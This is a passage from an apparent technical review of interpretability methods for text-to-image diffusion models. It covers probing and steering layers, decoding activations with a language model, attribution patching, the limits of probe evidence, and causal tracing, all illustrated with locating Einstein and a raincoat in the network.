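If the target for gender is an even split, 0.564 corresponds to about 90% of one gender and 0.085 to about 56%. Steering worked much better after self-attention, as expected from the probe results. In the last two rows, where the researchers retrained the layers' weights instead of steering their activations, self-attention was better for gender, but cross-attention was better for age and race. Retraining self-attention left the result for age slightly worse than in the unmodified model. The best layers to steer may therefore not be the best ones to retrain.

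The selected layers also overlapped across attributes. Zaleska and colleagues steered two to four self-attention layers for each direction, and every set included the one in the middle block. Three of the four layers they used for gender were the same three they used for age. Gender and age differed mainly in the direction of the change inside those layers. If people and clothes behave alike, Einstein's face and the coat could be most readable in the same layers, and a ranking of layers would not separate the two.

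Unlike "a photo of a person", the raincoat prompt names both the man and the garment. To find out whether this matters, Zaleska and colleagues took runs in which the model had drawn a man and trained probes to tell whether the prompt had been "a photo of a man" or had not asked for a man. Guessing on this task would be right half the time.

| Outcome | Test accuracy in telling chosen from prompted |
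|---|---|
| Younger person | 88.9% |
| Dark hair | 88.6% |
| Light hair | 80.4% |
| Happy | 79.3% |
| Woman | 70.5% |
| Older person | 68.6% |
| Man | 62.1% |
| Sad | 56.8% |

They conclude that the model uses different mechanisms for its own choices and for instructions. The accuracies show that the activations differ, but the probes may simply have detected the effect of an extra word in the prompt, which changes the text vectors that every cross-attention layer receives. The finished pictures might differ too, for instance if "a photo of a man" produces more typical men.

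Another of their experiments suggests that the two cases have a good deal in common. Steering directions for gender worked about equally well whether the probes learned them from open prompts (0.089 on the bias measure) or from prompts that stated the gender (0.087). The directions from open prompts changed the rest of the picture somewhat less. So results about attributes the prompt leaves open may carry over to a prompt that names Einstein, but nobody has shown this for an individual person.

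### Steering toward one president

Zaleska and colleagues come closest to studying a named person in a test that gives Stable Diffusion XL the prompt "a photo of the USA president". The model typically generates Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden. They trained probes to separate the images of Obama from the rest, then steered 100 images toward Obama at the 20 self-attention layers, out of 70, where the probes were most accurate. For comparison, they also steered at 20 random layers and at all 70. To measure how much steering changed each image, they computed the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the original and steered versions, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way.

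| Layers steered | Images that a classifier recognised as Obama | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| 20 best-probing | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 random | 51% | 0.932 |
| All 70 | 91% | 0.779 |

The difference between 83% and 51% is too large to be chance with 100 images, so the probes found layers that were more useful for this purpose. The difference between 83% and 91% could well be chance. Steering all the layers therefore gained little, if anything, over steering the best 20, and it changed the pictures much more.

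Zaleska and colleagues do not report how often Obama appeared without steering, although he was one of the model's usual answers. If 40 of the 100 pictures had already shown him and steering lost none of them, the random layers would have converted only 11 pictures and the best layers 43. If none had shown him, the random layers would have converted 51, and information about who appears would look much more widely spread across the layers. The comparison also depends on how the random layers were chosen. If they were drawn from all 70, about six of them would on average have been among the best 20. The researchers did report starting rates for a smaller test on FLUX.1, in which steering ten layers raised the share of women from 61% to 98%, or the share of men from 39% to 95%.

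The paper states that steering the 20 best layers gave the highest similarity to the original images, but the random layers scored higher. The random layers also failed more often to turn Trump into Obama, and a picture where steering fails naturally stays closer to the original. A fair comparison would adjust the steering strength until both sets of layers succeeded equally often, and then compare their similarity scores.

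It is also unclear how much of the steering direction is specific to Obama. The probe only had to distinguish him from a few other presidents, and skin colour or apparent age might have been enough. A classifier that chooses among presidents could take the same shortcut. A stricter test for Einstein would train the probe to distinguish him from other elderly men with white hair and a moustache, then check whether steering a picture of an unnamed man in a raincoat gave him Einstein's face without changing the coat. None of the steering tests that Zaleska and colleagues describe involves clothing.

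### Asking a language model about the activations

Every new concept needs new labels and new probes. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) instead trained a language model to answer questions about the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Other researchers had already built such decoders for the activations of language models.

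For a 512 × 512 image, a block of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium outputs 1,024 vectors of 1,536 numbers, one for each image token. A small convolutional network condenses them into 64 vectors of 4,096 numbers, the size that Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B uses for a token. These vectors go at the start of Llama's input, followed by a question. Training adjusts the convolutional network and a set of extra weights in Llama to make the correct answer more probable. Yamamoto and colleagues trained separate decoders for steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28, each on activations from blocks 8, 14 and 20 of the image model's 24.

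The training data came from 500,000 prompts, with one image for each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the roughly 2.5 million questions and answers. Some questions are about what the prompt specifies. For "A person repairs a bicycle beside an apartment stairwell", a question could be what the person is repairing. Others are about details the prompt leaves open, such as the colour of the letter in an image for "capital letter a". The researchers filtered out questions that GPT-5.6 Luna could answer confidently and correctly without seeing the prompt or the image.

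They then tested the decoders on 6,000 new questions about 1,000 new images. The results below are for step 6, with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge.

| Source of the answer | Details in the prompt | Details left open |
|---|---|---|
| Language decoder without activations | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| Language decoder with another image's activations | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| Vision-language model shown the image as decoded at step 6 | 24.0% | 43.5% |
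| Language decoder with the right activations | 55.3% | 66.6% |

A decoder given the wrong activations (second row) still answered 37.5% of the questions about open details correctly, because some answers are common. The right activations (last row) therefore added about 29 percentage points. The third row shows that much of this information was not yet visible in the picture, at least to a vision-language model of similar size. GPT-5.6 Luna, the judge for the main results, agreed with Gemini on more than 90% of the decoder's answers, but nobody checked either judge against human ratings.

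Two other baselines were a language model given only the prompt and a vision-language model given the prompt and the partly denoised image. Both scored about 80–90% on details in the prompt. The language decoder scored higher than both on details the prompt left open, at every step tested. The activations therefore contained information about the final image that these models did not get from the prompt or the partly denoised image.

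The decoder's 55.3% on details in the prompt is low by comparison. Either much of the prompt had not reached the image tokens by step 6, or the decoder could not read it there. Some of it may have remained in the text tokens, which this decoder does not read. Yamamoto and colleagues describe an October 2026 study by Dahary and colleagues that used a language model to read the text tokens for pictures of a single person. The study found that these tokens held substantial information about the final image, even at early steps. This fits the earlier finding that padding tokens in FLUX.1 gather information during denoising.

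### What becomes readable when

Between steps 6 and 21, the decoders' accuracy on details in the prompt stayed roughly level, while their accuracy on open details tended to rise. To see which details accounted for the rise, Yamamoto and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna sort the 3,000 questions about open details into 12 categories. Accuracy on the arrangement of the scene, the lighting and the camera's viewpoint improved little after step 6, which suggests that the model had largely settled these by then. Accuracy on clothing and hair, colour, texture and the exact type of an object improved a lot after step 6. For colour and material, it improved mostly between steps 6 and 13, and for the number of objects, mostly between steps 13 and 21.

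These questions covered only clothes that the prompt had not mentioned, so they don't show that the yellow raincoat forms after the layout. In "Albert Einstein wearing a yellow raincoat", the coat and its colour are details in the prompt, and accuracy for such details hardly changed from step to step. The late categories would include the coat's buttons or the colour of his trousers.

In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Görgün, Sammani and colleagues (2025) changed the prompt partway through generation and likewise found that the model fixed broad features of the scene early and accessories later. But they found that colour was also fixed early, perhaps because they named it in the new prompt.

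Yamamoto and colleagues point out that a low score can also mean the decoder failed to read information that was there. They also found that each decoder was generally most accurate near the denoising step they had trained it on and less accurate farther away, so how the model represents a picture's content seems to change during denoising. A probe or decoder trained on late steps could miss a coat that the model already represented at the start.

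### From an answer back to the components

A language decoder can also help find the components that affect its answer. The whole chain from the image model through the convolutional network to Llama is differentiable, so a researcher can calculate how a small change in any activation would alter the probability of a given answer.

Yamamoto and colleagues first tested whether the decoder reads something the image model relies on. They trained small sets of extra weights for Stable Diffusion so that the decoder would give a desired answer, such as "Pencil" when asked about the medium, and then checked whether the images showed that attribute. They tested eight attributes, mostly styles, plus lighting and rain. When they allowed only a small average change to the picture, 41% of images showed the attribute. The same training with a vision-language model in place of the decoder reached 16%,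 and Concept Sliders, an existing method that learns from pairs of prompts, reached 17%. When they allowed a larger change, the decoder reached 81% and Concept Sliders 76%. If the decoder had only learned accidental patterns in the activations, training the weights to produce the desired answers should not have changed the pictures as intended.

To score individual components, they used attribution patching, a fast way of estimating what would happen if one component's output came from a different run. They generated two images from the same noise with prompts that differ in one attribute, such as a red door in run $a$ and a blue door in run $b$. The decoder reads the activations $H$ after block 20 at step 6, and the researchers measure its preference for "red" over "blue":

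$$M=\log P(\text{red}\mid H)-\log P(\text{blue}\mid H)$$

Let $v_a$ and $v_b$ be everything that enters the image model at this step in the two runs, meaning the noisy latent and the encoded prompt, and let $o_c(v)$ be the output of component $c$ for the input $v$. The component's score is

$$S_c=\big(o_c(v_a)-o_c(v_b)\big)\cdot\sum_{i=1}^{32}\beta_i\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial o_c}\bigg|_{v_b+\lambda_i(v_a-v_b)}$$

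The first factor is the difference between the component's outputs in the two runs. The second is the rate at which the preference changes with that output, averaged over 32 inputs between the blue and red runs. The numbers $\lambda_i$, between 0 and 1, give each input's position between the two runs, and $\beta_i$ are the weights in the average. If a component outputs $(3,1)$ for the red door and $(1,2)$ for the blue one, the difference is $(2,-1)$. With an average rate of $(0.4,\,0.1)$, the score is $0.8-0.1=0.7$, so this component moves the decoder noticeably toward "red". A component that produces the same output in both runs scores zero, even if it is essential to the model.

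The averaging gives credit to redundant components that an estimate from a single run can miss. Suppose either of two parts, A or B, is enough for the answer "red", so that $M=1-(1-A)(1-B)$, with both parts at 1 in the red run and at 0 in the blue run. In the red run, the rate of change of $M$ with respect to A is $1-B=0$, so an estimate from that run alone would give A no credit. If both parts rise together from 0 to 1, this rate falls from 1 to 0 and averages ½, so each part receives half the credit.

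Yamamoto and colleagues scored 1,375 components in the first 21 blocks: the MLPs, the attention heads and the attention layers' constant terms. They counted each joint-attention head as two components, one for what it takes from text tokens and one for what it takes from image tokens. They scored the components on five attributes (rendering style, colour saturation, main subject, wetness and door colour) and averaged each component's scores over 16 pairs of prompts per attribute.

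The scores are only estimates, so the researchers tested them with real swaps on 16 new pairs per attribute. Starting from the noise of run $a$, they replaced the outputs of the top-scoring components with those from run $b$ at all 28 steps. A swap succeeded if GPT-5.6 Luna classified the resulting picture as having run $b$'s version of the attribute. Incoherent pictures counted as failures.

| Components swapped | Random | Ranked with a vision-language model | Ranked with the language decoder |
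|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 33% | 56% |
| 8 | 9% | 39% | 65% |
| 16 | 9% | 59% | 81% |
| 32 | 13% | 60% | 86% |

The random components were of the same kinds as the decoder's highest-ranked ones. Thirty-two components are about 2% of those scored, so a small part of the network was usually enough to change the attribute from one version to the other. The language decoder's advantage came mostly from style and wetness. The vision-language model, which judged the image as decoded at step 6, did about as well on door colour and main subject.

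The MLPs in the early blocks, especially the first, scored highly for every attribute at every step examined. To test whether the other top components were specific to one attribute, Yamamoto and colleagues trained extra weights on only eight components at a time and tried to change an attribute through them. They succeeded in 34% of images on average with the top eight for that attribute, 17% with the top eight for main subject, and 8% with eight random components.

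The gap varied a good deal between edits. Turning a vivid picture grey worked 33% of the time with the right components and 9% with the components for main subject. Turning a red door blue worked 33% of the time with the right components and 25% with those for main subject. This suggests that the components are partly specialised, and that door colour is one of the weaker examples of that specialisation.

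The ranking also changed with the denoising step. At later steps, attention to text tokens accounted for a smaller share of the scores, and the four highest-scoring components accounted for a larger share. Yamamoto and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model relies less on the prompt and more on the image it has already formed. They worked with one model and trained each decoder once, so another model, or even a second decoder for the same model, might give a different ranking.

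None of the five attributes was a named person or a garment. Door colour is closest to the yellow of the raincoat, because it belongs to one object. Swapping it succeeded in 50% of pairs with four components and 88% with 32. Main subject is closest to Einstein, and swapping it succeeded in 50% and 94% of pairs, but changing one kind of subject into another is a much coarser task than changing one man's face into another's. The judge scored only the attribute the researchers meant to change, so the swaps do not test separability.

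## What a successful probe leaves undecided

Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe on every layer of an image model, and the probe at layer 12 predicts with 96% accuracy whether the finished picture will show Einstein. The researcher concludes that Einstein is located at layer 12. To get from the accuracy to that conclusion, the researcher has to assume four things:

1. The probe reads information that the network has built up in its activations, and doesn't learn the task by itself.
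2. The label "Einstein" stands for Einstein, and not for something that usually accompanies him.
3. The network uses the information that the probe reads.
4. The layer where the probe reads best is the layer where the information arises.

Any of these can be false even when the probe is 96% accurate. Most work on testing them has used language models, so some of the tests need adapting for text-to-image models.

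### Reading the network or learning the task

A probe is itself a trained model, and a large enough one can learn almost any task if its input preserves the relevant facts. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do by itself. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. They also made up a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary got a random tag and kept it wherever it occurred. ELMo's training gave it no information about these tags, so a probe could get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

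| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a gap of 26.0 points. The probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% on the real tags, but it could also memorise nearly all the random ones, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

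For an image model, a researcher could generate pictures of 200 named people, train a probe to separate scientists from everyone else, and then, as a control, train a second probe to separate two random groups of names. If both did equally well, the first might only have memorised who is a scientist. This control doesn't work for Einstein alone, because the original probe already has to pick out a single name, and a randomly chosen name would be just as easy to pick out. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend them further.

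*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes a language model's states at successive positions in a chain of reasoning. Its control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe that detects only the position can't beat it. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. A researcher could apply the same control to pictures by shuffling the labels among images generated from the same prompt. If "a physicist at a blackboard" sometimes produces Einstein, a probe for Einstein that beats the shuffled version must be using information beyond the prompt.

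*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks reward pure memorisation in a way that language does not, because a random tag makes "love" always a noun or always a verb, whereas in real sentences it can be either. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random tags comes from the probe alone, since the network's activations may make words easy to recognise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. A probe that has to be complex to succeed then gets a worse score.

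Another control keeps the task and scrambles the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" activity because they had not corrected for the number of places they tested. The 2025 paper recommends training the same probe on $B$ copies of the network with random weights. If $k$ of them do at least as well as the real network, then

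$$p=\frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

With 20 randomised copies of a model, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. In one experiment, probes on Google's language model BERT predicted whether film reviews were positive. Every layer's probe did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech were distinguishable only in the middle layers.

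The random-weight baseline would be hard to beat for a prompt that names Einstein. Cross-attention feeds his name into the image network, and even random weights could pass on a trace of it. Late in denoising, the latent also contains his face. A researcher would have to give the random copies of the network the same latents and prompts, and count only the real network's advantage over them. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg's outline probes on Stable Diffusion easily beat such a baseline, but a prompt doesn't supply an object's outline the way it supplies Einstein's name.

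### What the label stands for

A probe can match the labels more often than another and still be worse at detecting Einstein. If the labelling program mislabels 4% of the pictures at random, a probe that detects Einstein perfectly will agree with it 96% of the time. If the program instead labels every old man with wild white hair as Einstein, a probe that detects such men will agree with it 100% of the time, even though it can't tell Einstein from the others.

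Correct labels don't remove the problem, because a probe can use anything that tends to appear with the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested this on ResNet50, a network that classifies photographs. For each of 148 objects, they trained an ordinary probe and collected 50 pictures that it wrongly classified as containing the object. They then trained a second probe with these false positives as its positive examples. On new pictures, half of which contained the object, the ordinary probes averaged 81% and the probes trained on false positives averaged 74%. Some of the false positives for a horse may have been pictures of cows, whose legs and flanks resemble a horse's, so the 74% need not come entirely from backgrounds such as fields and fences. Still, training on pictures of the object itself raised the average by only seven points.

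The same thing can happen with a person and a garment. Suppose a researcher has 500 pictures of Einstein and 500 of other men. Einstein wears a yellow raincoat in 450 of his pictures, and 450 of the other men don't wear one, so guessing from the coat alone would be right 90% of the time. Suppose also that layer 12 carries a clear signal for the coat and a weaker one for the face, and that the face signal alone separates Einstein from the other men 80% of the time.

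| Pictures | Einstein, coat | Einstein, no coat | Other man, coat | Other man, no coat | Accuracy from coat alone | Accuracy from face alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% match | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 90% | 80% |
| Balanced | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% | 80% |

If the two signals err independently, the best logistic probe weights each by its log odds of being correct. In the first set, the coat signal has a weight of $\ln(0.9/0.1)\approx2.2$ and the face signal has a weight of $\ln(0.8/0.2)\approx1.4$. If another man wears a raincoat and the face signal correctly indicates "not Einstein", the total is 2.2 − 1.4 = 0.8, and the probe gives a 69% probability that he is Einstein. The coat signal determines the probe's output whenever the two disagree, so the "Einstein probe" is effectively a raincoat detector with 90% accuracy.

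With equal numbers of all four combinations, the coat's weight is $\ln(0.5/0.5)=0$ and the probe uses only the face. Accuracy drops from 90% to 80%, but the new probe is better at detecting Einstein, since the first would get only half of the balanced pictures right. The finished pictures have to be balanced as well as the prompts, because the model may leave out a coat or add one. If the researcher can't generate more images, counting each of the 100 exceptions nine times has the same effect.

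A probe for Einstein can classify every picture in a balanced set correctly and still respond to the raincoat. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives a short proof, adapted here to the raincoat. Let $E=1$ if the picture shows Einstein and $C=1$ if it shows the coat, with 0 otherwise, and suppose the probe's score is $E+0.5\,C$. The four combinations score 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so a threshold at 0.75 classifies every picture correctly. Yet putting a coat on a man moves the score half as far as turning him into Einstein. To detect this, the researcher has to change only the coat and measure how far the score moves.

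Klein did the equivalent with text. One test used probes that separated surgeons' biographies from nurses' in two language models. In the training texts, occupation matched the usual gender 90% of the time. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, 65 probes were statistically tied with the most accurate one. When a language model swapped only the pronouns, gendered nouns and first names in the biographies, the occupation score shifted by an average of 9% to 42% of the gap between surgeons and nurses, depending on the probe. Balanced training brought the net shift close to zero here and in two other settings.

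Balancing worked less well for restaurant reviews, where the probe was for opinions of the service. Klein used an existing dataset in which people had rewritten reviews to change the opinion of the food. On Qwen, these changes still shifted the service probe's output by up to 28%, partly because the directions for food and service were similar. Balancing can remove a link that the probe learned from its training data, but not an overlap in the network's own activations. If an image model represents Einstein partly as "old man", balanced prompts won't separate the two.

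Probes can avoid contamination, though. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), linear probes on two small language models were almost perfect on their own concepts and at chance on the others.

### Information that the network doesn't use

A network can carry information that has no effect on its output. Belinkov describes experiments in which researchers trained models on data where a certain property was the same in every example, and so useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations.

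Amnesic probing tests for use by removing what the probe found. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a linear probe on BERT's final activations, removed the directions it relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until probes did hardly better than always giving the commonest answer. For a probe with a single direction $w$ of length 1, each removal is a projection:

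$$h'=h-(w\cdot h)\,w$$

With $w=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $h=(2,\,1)$, the dot product is 2, so $h'=(0.8,\,-0.6)$. The dot product of $w$ and $h'$ is 0, so that probe gets no information from $h'$. Elazar and colleagues then used BERT to predict words from the altered activations. Before any removal, BERT's predictions were right 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | After removing as many random directions |
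|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The last column is essential because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations ruins word prediction whichever ones are removed, so the first row shows little about grammatical relations. BERT clearly uses the coarse parts of speech, since word prediction drops by 32 points when they are removed, compared with about 4 for random directions. A probe could easily read phrase boundaries, but removing them did not harm word prediction.

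Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property hurt BERT's predictions, though six is too few to establish much. The input in these tests also included the word BERT had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered its score by 0.8 points, while random removal lowered it by about a quarter of a point. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase boundaries when the word is hidden.

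Amnesic probing can overstate or understate how much a network uses a property. Removing one property may also remove others that correlate with it. Elazar and colleagues checked this by giving BERT the true labels back and retraining its output layer, which restored most of the accuracy for everything except grammatical relations. A property can also seem unused because the network used it earlier, or because it is also present in a form that linear probes can't find. In an image model, later layers can also get the property from the prompt again. If a researcher removed Einstein's directions at layer 12 and his face still appeared, a later cross-attention layer might have taken his name from the prompt.

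Models do sometimes use the information a probe finds. Belinkov's review cites a study in which researchers adjusted a language model's activations using a probe for whether a verb should be singular or plural, and the model then did better on sentences designed to test this. The review concludes that probes can support relative claims about how easily information can be extracted, but that claims about whether a model uses the information need an intervention.

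### Peaks and gaps across the layers

The fourth premise fails if information builds up gradually. Suppose that the scores of a probe are normally distributed, that the averages for Einstein pictures and other pictures lie a distance $2m$ apart, and that the scores in each group have standard deviation $\sigma$. With equal numbers of both, the best accuracy is $\Phi(m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here are two invented networks:

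| After layer | Network A: $m$ and $\sigma$ | Network B: $m$ and $\sigma$ | Accuracy in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 and 1 | 1.2 and 2 | 73% |
| 8 | 1.2 and 1 | 1.2 and 1 | 88% |
| 12 | 1.8 and 1 | 1.2 and 0.67 | 96% |

In network A, each layer adds the same small amount of signal for Einstein. In network B, the first four layers add all of that signal, and the later ones only cancel unrelated variation. If layers after the twelfth add new variation, the probe's accuracy falls again, so it peaks at layer 12 in both networks even though the signal doesn't originate there in either.

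Some of the information a probe finds may be present before the first layer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeated an experiment in which probes predict the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations for their names. The word vectors that enter the first layer already accounted for about 45% of the variation, so only the improvement beyond that can be attributed to the layers.

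The ranking of layers can also depend on the measure. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, probes predicted parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher at the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that the first-layer probe relied more on recognising individual words.

The best of many probes may also lead by chance. One probe for each of 70 layers at each of 50 denoising steps makes 3,500 in total. With 200 test pictures and a true accuracy of 90%, each accuracy estimate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so among many equally good layers, one will come out several points ahead by luck. Testing on new pictures would show whether its lead is real.

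Low accuracy is just as ambiguous. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, give the reason in one equation. Let $O$ be the facts about the scene, $Z$ the activations, $p$ the true probabilities of the facts given the activations, and $q$ the probe's estimates of them. The probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy, is

$$L=H(O\mid Z)+D(p\,\Vert\,q)$$

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even with a perfect probe of the activations, and the second is the error added by the actual probe's imperfections. An experiment measures only their sum, so a large error may mean that the activations lack the information or that the probe is too weak to extract it.

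Huang and colleagues measured how much vision transformers, which analyse images rather than generate them, represent about which features belong to which object. The full set of image tokens held almost all of this information, but a single token that summarises the image held less than half, largely in products of pairs of activations, which a linear probe cannot read.

A linear probe can miss a property that depends on the product of two features. Suppose a picture shows Einstein beside another man, and one of them is wearing a coat. Let $a$ be 1 if Einstein is on the left and −1 if he is on the right, and let $b$ be the same for the coat. Einstein is wearing the coat exactly when $ab=1$, and no weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ separates these cases from the rest. A linear probe for whether he is wearing it would be at chance even if the activations contained both numbers. *Excess Separability*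 (2026) makes the general point that a negative result shows only that a property isn't linearly readable at the place tested.

### Steering, and a dispute about patching

Steering a picture successfully along a direction, as Zaleska and colleagues and Yamamoto and colleagues did, is stronger evidence than probe accuracy, because the picture can change only if later layers respond. But steering may produce activations that never occur in a normal run. Zaleska and colleagues also chose the steering strength separately for each task. Success at a strength chosen this way shows that the direction can control the picture, but leaves open whether it normally does.

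*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a unit can carry information about the input without affecting the output. Its example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input, $x$, to its output. The hidden activations are $(x,\,0,\,x)$ and the output weights are $(0,\,2,\,1)$, so the output is $0\cdot x+2\cdot0+1\cdot x=x$. Only the third unit does the copying. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant.

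Now run the network on 1 and patch in a value from a run on 5, but only along the direction $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which combines the first two units. The activations are $(1,0,1)$ and $(5,0,5)$. Their difference along $v$ is $4/\sqrt2$, and adding that amount of $v$ gives

$$(1,0,1)+\frac{4}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{(1,1,0)}{\sqrt2}=(3,2,1)$$

The output is $2\cdot2+1=5$, the same as if the patch had replaced the third unit. An experimenter who saw only this result would conclude that the first two units carry the input to the output, which they never do in a normal run. The disconnected unit differed between the runs, and the patch transferred that difference to the dormant unit.

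Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, using sentences about Mary and John. They used an optimisation method to search for single directions that carry the order of the names. Patching along one such direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 47%. After they removed the direction's disconnected part, which could not affect the layer's output, the reduction was 13.5%. Replacing the layer's whole activation slightly strengthened the preference. A direction in the residual stream, the running sum of all layers' outputs, reversed the preference with or without its disconnected part.

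They also showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to making a small edit to the weights. An edit could therefore install a new fact through a dormant route, which would explain why editing facts can work in layers that causal tracing did not identify.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), written by some of the search method's developers, rejects the word "illusion" and argues that the test would condemn good explanations too. It takes the direction of the third unit in the three-unit network, which does the copying, and removes its disconnected part. Patching then gives 1.8 instead of 5. But this result depends on not rescaling the shortened direction to length 1, as the patching formula requires. Once rescaled, it gives the full 5, and so does the combined direction $v$ after the same treatment.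 With or without rescaling, the test cannot single out the third unit in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction between the directions artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden layer swaps their roles. They think it becomes meaningful when the directions belong to different components of a real model.

The reply is stronger on the GPT-2 evidence. Patching the MLP direction changed the name the model predicted in only 4% of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components contribute to the answer, so one can matter without changing it. The two groups therefore disagree about what to call the result, but neither thinks the MLP layer normally carries information about the order of the names.

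Wu and colleagues also used the method to patch a learned direction before and after the layer in question. The success rate rose from about 11% at the layer's input to 69% at its output. For Einstein, a comparison like this would be much better evidence of where the information arises than a peak in probe accuracy.

### Explanations that fit equally well

More pictures reduce random error but may not narrow the explanations to one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls an explanation identifiable if no other explanation of the kinds a researcher allows answers the questions about the network as well. The paper distinguishes two ways an explanation can fail to be identifiable.

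The main problem with probes is underspecification, meaning that many of them fit the same data equally well and the fit doesn't show which one reflects how the network works. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues could separate all 148 objects perfectly in training because they had 100 pictures per object and far more activations than pictures. The direction a probe finds then depends on the training algorithm, so two researchers with the same activations could steer along different "Einstein directions". More pictures would rule out some of these directions, but if Einstein's hair and moustache always appeared together, no number of pictures would show which one a probe was reading. The paper's main remedy is to allow only certain kinds of explanation, such as simple probes.

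The main problem with interventions is redundancy, since several routes can each produce the same face. To address this, the paper recommends using more targeted interventions and reporting every explanation that survives, rather than just one.

Scientists often face this problem and choose the simplest explanation. The paper accepts simplicity as a guide but points out that many incompatible circuits can remain even among the smallest. It also warns against mistaking a limit on the search for a finding about the model. For example, a study that probes only cross-attention layers could never locate Einstein in an MLP.

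### Controls for a probing claim

Most of these controls need no retraining of the image model. The researcher can reuse saved activations for new labels and new probes, while random copies and interventions require further runs. For the claim that Einstein is located at layer 12, they would be:

| Part of the claim | Control | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The network supplies the information | The same probe on randomised copies of the network and on shuffled labels, with new test pictures | The probe does about as well |
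| The information is about Einstein | Hand-checked labels, balanced garments, and pairs of pictures that differ only in the coat | The score moves with the coat |
| The network uses it | Removal of the probe's directions, compared with removal of as many random ones | The face survives, or random removal does equal damage |
| It arises at layer 12 | The same test on the layer's input and output, repeated with new noise and prompts | The input does as well as the output |
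| It is absent from other layers | Nonlinear probes, separate image positions, and the text tokens | One of these finds it |
| The probe's direction is the normal route | Steering within the normal range of activations, and replacement of the layer's whole activation from another run | Only an extreme change along the direction has an effect |

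## Restoring and substituting activations: causal tracing and prompt swaps

A direct way to test whether a layer matters for Einstein's face is to copy the layer's activation from a run that draws him into a run that doesn't. In 2023, Basu and colleagues did this for the layers of Stable Diffusion. They adapted causal tracing, which other researchers had used to locate facts in the middle MLP layers of language models.

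### Causal tracing step by step

For the raincoat prompt, the procedure would go like this:

1. In the clean run, the model draws the prompt as usual, and the experimenter saves every layer's activations at every denoising step.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "Albert Einstein", so the picture no longer shows him.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays in place, but at every step the experimenter replaces one layer's activation with the saved one from the clean run.

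The experimenter makes a separate restored run for each layer and compares the pictures. Basu and colleagues measured a layer's indirect effect as

$$E_i=\left|C(x_i^{\text{restored}},y)-C(x^{\text{corrupted}},y)\right|$$

where $C(x,y)$ is CLIP's score for how well image $x$ matches caption $y$. If the corrupted picture scores 0.22 and restoring layer 12 raises the score to 0.29, the effect is 0.07. Taken literally, the absolute value would also reward a layer that made the match worse. But the corrupted score is the same for every layer, so they simply ranked the layers by the score of the restored picture, which avoids the problem.

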